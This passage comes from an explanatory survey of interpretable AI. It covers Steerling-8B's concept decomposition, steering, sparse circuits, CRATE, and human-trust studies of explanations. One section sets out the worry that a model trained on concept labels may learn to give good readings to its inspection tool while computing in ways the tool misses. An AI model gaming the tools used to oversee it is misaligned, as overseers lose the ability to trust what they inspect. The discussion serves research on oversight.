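Here h is the hidden state. The first part, k, adds up the named concepts. Each has its own fixed list of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, u, does the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own. The residual, ε, is what remains. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

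A token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so the score of the whole equals the scores of the three parts added together:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the list of output weights for token y. Each concept therefore contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed number, which is its pull on that token. The table shows how Steerling might score "rates" as the next word after "The central bank raised interest". All the numbers and some of the concepts are invented.

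| Part | Activation | Pull on "rates" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banking | 0.62 | 5.0 | +3.1 |
| Investing and capital markets | 0.35 | 4.0 | +1.4 |
| Second-person address | 0.10 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Unnamed concept 51,207 | 0.52 | 5.0 | +2.6 |
| Unnamed concept 8,813 | 0.40 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Other unnamed concepts | – | – | +0.7 |
| Residual | – | – | +0.9 |
| **Total** | | | **7.6** |

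If "rate" scored 6.6, one point less than "rates", "rates" would be about 2.7 times as likely as "rate". Setting "central banking" to zero would lower the score of "rates" by exactly 3.1, but it would also change other tokens' scores.

The three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state because the residual is defined as whatever the other two leave over. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the parts are meaningful. Anyone could get one from an ordinary language model by picking directions at random, calling them "sports" and "law", and assigning the rest to a residual.

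Steerling's sum is more informative because of how Guide Labs trained the model. The concept loss ties the activations to the labels. Training also randomly blanks out some of the residual, so the model learns not to depend on it.

### How much passes through named concepts?

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the finished model's output, measured as their share of the total size of the three parts' contributions. It had earlier reported 84% in *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release. Both figures combine named and unnamed concepts, and the company does not give a figure for named concepts alone.

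In the invented example, the named concepts contribute 4.2, the unnamed ones 2.5 and the residual 0.9, so all the concepts together account for 88% of the score and the named ones for 55%. If the named concepts had contributed 0.7 and the unnamed ones 6.0, the concepts together would still account for 88%, but the named ones for only 9%.

The measure also doesn't distinguish positive contributions from negative ones. If named concepts add 4, unnamed concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the combined share of named and unnamed concepts is again 88%. But the total score is 2, and removing the residual would halve it.

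*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through concepts. Guide Labs later found that a smaller model trained without the residual performed clearly worse. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing. The company kept the residual, but reports that deleting it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so a model may not need the residual much after training.

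### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs tested the concept names on people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in text labelled with that concept. Nine people who saw only these lists judged that the words formed a recognisable concept 55% of the time, were borderline 27% of the time, and were incoherent or noisy 17% of the time.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters were not approving every plausible name.

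This is good evidence that the program names groups of words well. But the participants saw nothing from inside Steerling, and a name can describe a group of texts perfectly while the model's variable of the same name does something else.

A separate measure addresses this by checking which tokens each concept boosts most. Mistral rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means many of the tokens are off-topic and 4 means most of them fit.

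Even a concept that fits its name can have other effects. One concept for academic and commercial publishing raises the scores of "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin", but it also lowers the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints", which have no obvious connection to publishing. When the company subtracted the whole concept to stop the model writing about publishing, those two words became more likely. The company now subtracts only the score increases that the concept causes.

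### Does Steerling only look interpretable?

Critics of the release objected that training a model on concept labels might only make it look interpretable. Some safety researchers warn against training a model to produce good readings on the tool used to inspect it, because it may learn to produce those readings while computing its output in a way the tool doesn't detect. For example, Steerling could learn to activate "medicine" whenever a text is about medicine, without using that concept to choose its words.

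In its technical report, Guide Labs answers by distinguishing whether a concept's value affects the output from whether the concept's name accurately describes what the value carries. In Steerling the value must affect the output, because the output layer adds it to the score. Guide Labs accepts that leakage would make the name inaccurate, and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The name would then be incomplete, even though the contribution of "sports" would still be exact.

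To discourage leakage, the company replaced the model's own concept predictions with the labels during training, as Koh and colleagues had done. It did this every time at first, then half the time, and had stopped by the end of training, because there are no labels when people use the model. The names fitted the favoured tokens about as well afterwards.

None of the company's four measures of interpretability directly tests whether a named concept carries information beyond what its name describes. Researchers could test this for the "sports" concept by checking whether its activation can be used to tell sports articles about men from those about women.

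This answers the objection that the concepts have no effect, but only partly resolves the worry about what they mean. The critics' other objection also still partly applies, because the model can use the unnamed concepts and the residual.

The layers that set the activations are as opaque as those in any other language model. The concept module holds only about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the company says it does not claim the whole model is understandable. ProtoPNet, the bird classifier described earlier, has the same limitation.

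In one example, a user asks Steerling whether to put all their savings into one stock, and it recommends diversifying. The two concepts that contribute most to part of the answer are "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These describe the answer's subject but don't explain why the model advised against the idea, and they could easily have ranked highest if it had recommended buying the stock. Most concepts in the library are topics like these, so the library is better suited to showing what an answer is about than how the model reasoned.

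### Steering by concepts

Users can also turn concepts up or down while Steerling writes, which developers call steering. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates this by steering one generic prompt towards five different subjects.

To strengthen a concept, the program adds the concept's list of numbers to the hidden state in several inner layers. The remaining layers then process the altered state, so the simple sum for the final step cannot predict the result.

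Guide Labs tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model scored each piece of writing from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before special training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after special training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

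At first, steering could not activate about a third of the less common concepts at any strength, even though the model had a variable for each. The company then trained Steerling to respond to steering. Steering now expresses a concept more strongly than prompting does but produces worse writing, and the two are about equal overall, although the company measured the prompting score on the earlier version of the model. Steering may still be useful where a user could override or argue with a prompt.

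Guide Labs has also used steering for safety. Its paper *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that steering cut harmful responses to a set of dangerous prompts from 80% to 29%. One method suppresses the concepts behind a harmful answer, and another copies in the pattern of concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that".

The second method would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too, so something else has to determine when to apply it. The post does not report how often steering spoiled harmless answers. It reports that steering did better than training on 10,000 corrected examples, but the training was done on a different model, a Llama model. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test the approach's reliability.

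### Tracing answers to the prompt and the training data

Steerling can also estimate which words in a prompt mattered, and it relies less than SHAP on unnatural test inputs. It is a diffusion model, which learns to write by filling in hidden words, so a prompt with a hidden word is a normal input. Guide Labs uses such prompts as the baseline for measuring each word's effect. The results are still estimates, unlike the exact sum for concepts.

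Steerling's ability to trace outputs to training data is much weaker than some of Guide Labs' publicity suggests. The company wrote in March 2026 that it could trace an output to the documents that "shaped it". The technical report withdraws that claim and says that the system finds similar text and does not measure influence. A small network converts Steerling's hidden state into the format of a separate model, which has indexed all 11 billion chunks of training data, and a search returns the closest matches.

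Documents similar to an answer may not have caused it, as the hospital example showed. In one of the company's own demonstrations, the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" leads to passages about Abraham Lincoln. These passages are on a related subject, but the model can't have learned that fact from them.

### What does it cost?

Ismail and colleagues measured the concept module's effect on performance by comparing models that were identical except for the module. They did this at three sizes, for both ordinary and diffusion language models. The learning curves with and without the module almost overlapped on five benchmarks, and they concluded that interpretability was a "fixed tax" that did not grow with the model.

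Guide Labs later ran a larger set of comparisons and fitted curves for how loss falls with computing power:

loss ∝ C^α

C is the amount of computation, and a more negative α means faster improvement. For ordinary language models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, the figures were −0.053 and −0.072. Both kinds of model therefore appeared to improve faster with the module. The company's explanation is that the concept library is far too big for the smallest models, where it makes up 89% of all parameters. Those models do badly as a result, which makes the later improvement look steeper.

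The experiments therefore show no sign of a growing penalty, but they cover a limited range. The largest comparison models without concepts used about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in training, while Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 760 times as many. The company did not train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concepts. It predicted from the small models that Steerling's loss would be 2.61, but the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. All four interpretability measures improved with scale, though the results for individual models were noisy.

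The company also compared Steerling with other open models of about its size, using their developers' published scores. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **46.4** | **44.4** | **51.6** |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
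| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average, although they used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The average includes two older models that Steerling beats. Steerling is about 16 percentage points behind OLMo 2 and 10 behind LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model.

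These gaps do not show how much interpretability lowers performance, because the models also differ in data and training. Some of Steerling's weaknesses had other causes. For example, its MMLU score fell during the second half of its main training because the program was hiding too many words, and further training with fewer hidden words raised it again.

All these rivals came out between 2023 and early 2025, and today's strongest models are far ahead of them. The leading systems can now prove new theorems, while Steerling solved 8% of a set of competition problems for school students and 11% of a set of basic programming exercises. Nobody has shown that a model built this way can match the leading systems. The module should take up a smaller share of larger models, and the company expects it to be less than 1% of the parameters in a very large model with the same concept library.

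### Networks with very few connections

Steerling leaves the inner layers opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's inner layers readable by removing most of their connections, so that each neuron has only a few to trace. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

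They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other part held at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type, and the model produces the matching mark.

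Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close one bracket when it needed two. The model made this mistake when they tested it, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a neat diagram, because the explanation predicted an error that nobody had noticed.

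The method takes a lot of labour and computing power. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of Steerling's eight billion parameters. At a given size, sparser models are also less capable. Sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading systems. The researchers have also tried training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one so that people can study the copy, but those results are preliminary.

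Some of the small circuits may also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on models trained on simple stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then used the pruning program to find a circuit for a nonsense task, completing sentences that called for "he" or "she" with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. Pruning can therefore create a behaviour that the original model does not have.

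In another test, a model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences about two people. The researcher pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman. When both people were the same sex, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were nearly always wrong because they relied on a shortcut that the full model did not use.

The replication switched parts off completely instead of holding them at their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Its author blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to help test whether individual weights can be understood across all the training text, instead of isolating a circuit for one task.

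### Layers derived from a stated goal

In 2023 Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduced CRATE, which they call a "white-box transformer". A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and engineers arrived at its design largely by trial and error. CRATE's designers instead began with a goal for how a network should represent its input, and worked out what each layer would have to do to move towards it. For an image divided into patches, the goal is to maximise

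R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z holds the lists of numbers that represent the patches. R measures how spread out those lists are overall, and Rᶜ measures how spread out they are around a set of simple patterns, U, that the network learns. The last term counts the nonzero numbers in Z. A good representation therefore keeps different things apart, packs similar things closely together and uses few nonzero numbers for each.

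Each layer works towards this goal in two steps. The first pulls the patches towards the learned patterns, and is very similar to attention, the operation an ordinary transformer uses to combine information from different positions. The second sets small values to zero.

Researchers can measure whether each layer brings the representation closer to the goal. This makes each layer's purpose clear, but the learned patterns still have no names. A person who knows that a layer compresses its input still can't say why the network labelled a photograph "husky".

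The loss of accuracy on images was modest. An early CRATE model with about 23 million parameters classified 70.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary transformer of similar size. A later version, CRATE-α, reached 85.1% with a larger network, more training data and some changes to the derived layers. The language versions have been small, so it is unclear how much accuracy the approach would lose at Steerling's size.

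## Do people trust glass-box systems for good reasons?

Advocates of glass-box models expect that people who can see how a model works will know when to follow it and when to overrule it. Researchers have tested this by giving volunteers a model's advice, showing only some of them how the model works, and recording what they decide.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Studies of "trust" often measure different things. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments that seem to conflict. One measured trust by how often people accepted a program's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that explanations increased it. The other used a questionnaire about how much people trusted a university-admissions algorithm, and found that explanations made no difference.

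Scharowski and colleagues regard trust as an attitude, and only the questionnaire measured it. The hotel experiment measured reliance, which is how far people act on a system's advice. One can change without the other. In an older study they cite, people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

A hospital or court needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is, rather than simply more trust or more reliance. Miller (2022) points out in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that a good explanation of a poor model should lower people's trust in it. If a study reports only that trust rose, the explanations may therefore have failed. To tell, researchers have to know how good the model is and, ideally, compare a better model with a worse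 one. In one design that Miller recommends, people try out two systems of different quality and then choose one to handle new tasks, without seeing its answers first. If the explanations work, more people should choose the better system.

People can rely on a model more and make worse decisions. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and either accepts it or gives the opposite one.

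| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the model's answer when it is right (80 questions) | 70 | 74 |
| Accepts the model's answer when it is wrong (20 questions) | 5 | 15 |
| **Total accepted** | **75** | **89** |
| **Correct decisions** | **85** | **79** |

With explanations, the user accepts 14 more answers and might well report more trust in the model, but makes six more mistakes. The model alone gets 80 answers right. The user's judgement improves on that without explanations, when the user gets 85 right. With explanations the user gets only 79 right, which is slightly worse than accepting every answer.

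### The apartment experiments

The best-known test of a readable model is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

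The model was a simple weighted sum. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or all eight that were on the screen. The two-feature version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers built the two versions to give the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for every apartment but one, so differences in people's behavior came almost entirely from how the model looked.

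The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. They then priced twelve more without being told the answers. For each one, people with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing its predictions. The paper's test statistics imply a large advantage over the other groups with a model, about 0.9 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average.) But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

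The last two apartments were designed to test whether people would notice when the formula was badly wrong. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in an apartment with only one bedroom. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000, far too much. People who saw a formula corrected the price less than people with a black box did, even though seeing the value placed on a bathroom should have helped them notice the error. The difference was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly $37,000.

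The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the formula did not clearly change how far people moved from the model's price. But people with any version of the model priced this apartment less accurately than people who had no model.

New York prices are unusual, so the second experiment used prices divided by ten and 750 new people. The results were similar, but the harm from seeing the formula was larger, at about 0.34 standard deviations for the three-bathroom apartment.

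### Deciding before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and then revised their prices after seeing its predictions. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, a common measure of reliance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The two-feature formula swayed people no more than the eight-feature black box did. The black box swayed them about as much as the same predictions did when the researchers said a human expert had made them.

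This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that pricing it first had made them look at it properly. They tested this on 800 more people, half of whom saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again, by about 0.36 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

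Another possible cause in the first two experiments was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who knew the formula could guess the model's inflated price accurately, and may have stuck to their guess. But the fourth experiment did not ask anyone to guess the model's prediction, and the harm still appeared, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

These results make a reasonable case for asking doctors or loan officers for their own judgement before they see the model. They do not prove that this works, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to decide before or after seeing the model. The third experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, such as a much shorter practice session. The evidence for the warning is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw it.

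All four experiments used one kind of formula for one kind of decision. A short rule list might distract people less, since it has fewer numbers to read. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst of all the groups with a model, which suggests that the amount of detail matters.

### Following a model that is wrong

In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula did not make people rely on the model more in ordinary cases. Some studies of post-hoc explanations have found a general increase in reliance, including when the model was wrong. Kartikeya (2021), in *Examining Correlation Between Trust and Transparency with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 50 people to read restaurant reviews and guess each reviewer's star rating. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Half also saw the model's confidence and the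 words that had influenced its prediction, according to LIME.

| Model's prediction | Moved towards it, prediction only | Moved towards it, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 60% |
| Slightly wrong | 33% | 56% |
| Badly wrong | 50% | 65% |

On a questionnaire afterwards, the group with explanations reported slightly less trust in the model than the other group, though the difference was not statistically significant. The questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect on behaviour. But the experiment was very small, and the confidence scores may have caused some of the change.

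*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) examined interactive ways of presenting explanations and also found more over-reliance, which it attributed partly to people feeling they understood the system better. Participants who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right and they were wrong, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when it was wrong. Overall, trust did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

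Technical training does not seem to prevent this. According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. The team included Caruana and two of the creators of Microsoft's *InterpretML*, who had reason to hope for a better result. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes survey evidence that data scientists especially trust the most widely used tools and tend to take SHAP's charts at face value. It adds that someone who has spent months building a model may readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

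### What the larger reviews found

Single experiments can mislead, so the evidence comes mainly from meta-analyses, which combine many studies. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Two-thirds of the studies relied mainly on questionnaires, so the result mostly describes what people say, and it does not show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

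Other reviews have looked at whether people make better decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on tasks such as classifying images or texts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The table gives their main results in standard deviations, where a positive figure means that the first group did better:

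| Review | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI advice with explanations vs no advice | +0.52 |
| Haag | AI advice with explanations vs AI advice alone | +0.09 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI vs person alone | +0.53 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI vs whichever does better alone | −0.35 |

AI advice helps people a good deal, but explaining the advice adds only 0.09 standard deviations to their performance. If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is less than one point. The true gain may be even smaller. In the studies that Haag judged least likely to be biased, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in the least reliable studies it was 0.28. The gain did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for lists of influential features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for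 counterfactuals.

Vaccaro and colleagues report a more encouraging result, that people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations. But the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Haag's figure of 0.09 is better evidence of explanations' effect because it comes from comparisons between groups within the same study. Vaccaro and colleagues also had AI agents extract the data, and checked only small samples by hand.

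The last row of the table matters most to an organisation deciding whether to put a person in charge of a model. On average, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two did alone, like the user with explanations in the invented example. This comparison uses only 171 of the review's 1,955 results because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

Neither review offers much evidence about glass-box models specifically. Most studies in Haag's review used explanations produced afterwards for an opaque model, and a generative AI's explanation is usually more text from the same system. The apartment experiments remain important because participants saw the model's actual formula. Haag suggests directly comparing readable models with post-hoc explanations once there are enough studies of both.

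### Does feedback make explanations useful?

People may need to find out when a model is wrong before an explanation can help them predict its next mistake. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. The typical study had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right.

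Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, the pair did better by 0.30, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. Only 24 of the 370 results came from studies with both, and none of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback.

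In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Each person made a set of predictions alone, then revised them after seeing those of an opaque model that was about 79% accurate. The researchers randomly chose who also saw a chart of what had influenced the model, and who learned the outcome after each revision.

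Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations. The charts raised it by only 0.09 to 0.15, which was not a reliable effect, and they did not make people's predictions more accurate. The charts also did not help more when people received feedback, which counts against the explanation that Berger and colleagues propose. But each person revised only ten predictions that counted, which left little time to learn a model's weaknesses.

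Feedback also made people more erratic, which is partly why it clearly improved accuracy in only one of the study's two rounds. The share of revisions that went beyond the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People were especially likely to go against the model after following it and finding that their own first answer had been better. They seem to have reacted to its latest mistake, when they should have judged it on its whole record.

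### Would experienced professionals do better?

Defenders of glass-box models can fairly object that a doctor who uses the same risk score for years is in a different position from someone paid $2.50 to price twelve apartments. The doctor knows the subject, has more at stake and can learn where the score goes wrong.

Some evidence supports this objection. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited from online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did. Ahn and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin that tested four kinds of explanation. None helped participants calibrate their trust when they knew little about the subject, but two helped modestly when they knew more. In three studies with detailed enough records, Berger and colleagues found that people gradually learned to follow a better-performing AI if the task gave them useful signals.

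Professionals can also trust a system too much. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* cites a study by Bussone and colleagues in which users of clinical decision-support systems tended to rely too much on the system's recommendation over their own expertise. Ahn and colleagues mention another small clinical study in which explanations made users more inclined to follow an AI's advice. That would help patients only if the advice was usually right in the cases where users would otherwise have rejected it.

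The argument about years of use is harder to assess. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments and lists long-term effects among the subjects that still need study. Experience could also make matters worse, because a doctor who has seen a score be right 500 times may stop checking it and then miss the patient whose unusual history the score does not take into account. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning departments to use a readable score or an opaque one with the same predictions, and comparing how often staff caught serious errors in the first month and after two years.

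### Readability for developers and auditors

Another reply is that readable models are mainly useful to the people who build and inspect them. The apartment experiments support this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could easily design their trap apartments because they could see how much the formula added for a bathroom. They note that such weaknesses would have been harder to find in a black box. The researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data and the physician who smoothed the sepsis curves used readable models in the same way.

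These people were looking for faults in the model, had time to study it, and could think up cases to test it on. The participants, however, had to price one apartment after another, and the formula was one more thing to read. A formula can therefore help an auditor find a mistake even if it makes a user more likely to miss the same mistake.

However, the evidence for this reply is mostly case reports, while the evidence against relying on users comes from randomised experiments. Kaur and colleagues' results also suggest that people who inspect models for a living can trust their tools too much. A fair test would be to plant known faults in several models, give auditors either a readable or an opaque version of each, and count the faults they find and the false alarms they raise.

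Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that organisations show users a model's formula only when they ask for it, and automatically warn them about unusual cases. In the apartment experiments, the researchers knew which cases were unusual because they had chosen them. A real system would need a second model to detect such cases, and users would have to decide how far to trust that model as well.

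## Does transparency make a decision more ethical?

In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's formula often made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. But transparency may also matter to the person whom the decision affects. A prisoner denied parole may deserve to know why, whether or not the parole board decided any better for seeing how the model worked. The ethical argument for glass-box models runs roughly as follows:

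1. Anyone who makes a decision that seriously affects a person owes that person the reasons for it.
2. A glass-box model lets people read the real reasons, while a black box leaves them with an approximation at best.
3. People can contest and correct reasons that they can see.
4. So, other things being equal, it is ethically better to use a glass-box model.

### Do people have a right to reasons?

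The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on the basis of what she calls informed self-advocacy. People live under institutions that they did not choose and cannot easily leave, such as courts and benefits offices. To look after their own interests, they need to know the rules well enough to plan ahead and to object if somebody applies them wrongly. For example, a borrower who knows that late payments count heavily can set up automatic payments.

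Other philosophers think decision-makers owe people proper consideration of their case as well as disclosure. A parole board could give a prisoner an accurate printout of their score and still wrong them by never asking whether the score suited their case.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that insisting on explanations in medicine can lead to deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually disproved this. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, proof that something works matters more than an account of why. He calls a blanket preference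 for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". If a readable model misses 80 in every 1,000 cancers and an opaque one misses 50, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss 30 more per 1,000.

London would restrict each model to the tasks on which researchers have proved its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. He would also test it against ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients, rather than let hospitals trust it just because it has a high AUC. Few models tested only on past records could meet that standard.

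He also thinks the pneumonia study shows the need to match a model to its purpose, not the need for readable models. But researchers noticed the mismatch in the 1990s because one of their models had produced a rule they could read.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend the preference for readable models against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that the benefits of an accurate model depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so preferring black boxes could also harm patients.

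London's argument depends on a real difference in accuracy, and the difference in the heart-attack survey was tiny. The argument also suits medicine better than lending or parole. A patient and a doctor usually want the same outcome, so a more accurate diagnosis serves both. The interests of a bank and a loan applicant partly conflict, and proof that the bank predicts defaults well does not show the applicant that it treated them fairly.

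### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics hold machines to a standard people could not meet. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later, perhaps sincerely, give income as the reason for approval. Judges try hard to be impartial, but research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects them about as much as it affects jurors.

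Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but think it should cover the kind of reasons people give each other. If Mary says she stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, most people would not ask for an account of her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues therefore object to rules requiring access to a model's inner workings, especially if hospitals or courts would have to use a less accurate model as a result.

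Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. A county can publish a score card but not the contents of a judge's mind, and it seems reasonable to ask for more openness where it is easy to provide. A faulty model also repeats its error in every court that uses it, while a prejudiced judge affects only their own cases. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

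Zerilli and colleagues are more persuasive about the level of detail. Most applicants would learn more from two true sentences about their late payments than from 30 curves. That is a reason to keep glass-box models short or summarise them well, but it doesn't favour black boxes, because a summary is useful only if it is true.

### Real reasons and good reasons

A glass-box model does show the real reasons for a score, as the second premise claims, but those reasons may not justify the decision. The CORELS rule list predicts arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. A 19-year-old man given that prediction has the complete and accurate reason for it, but he could fairly object that he chose neither his age nor his sex.

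A doctor can sometimes justify a decision without knowing exactly how a model reached its answer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians do this. The claim is plausible when the doctor can also cite symptoms and test results, but much weaker when a model's output is the main ground for the decision, as it may be for an automated loan refusal.

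### Amazon's recruiting tool

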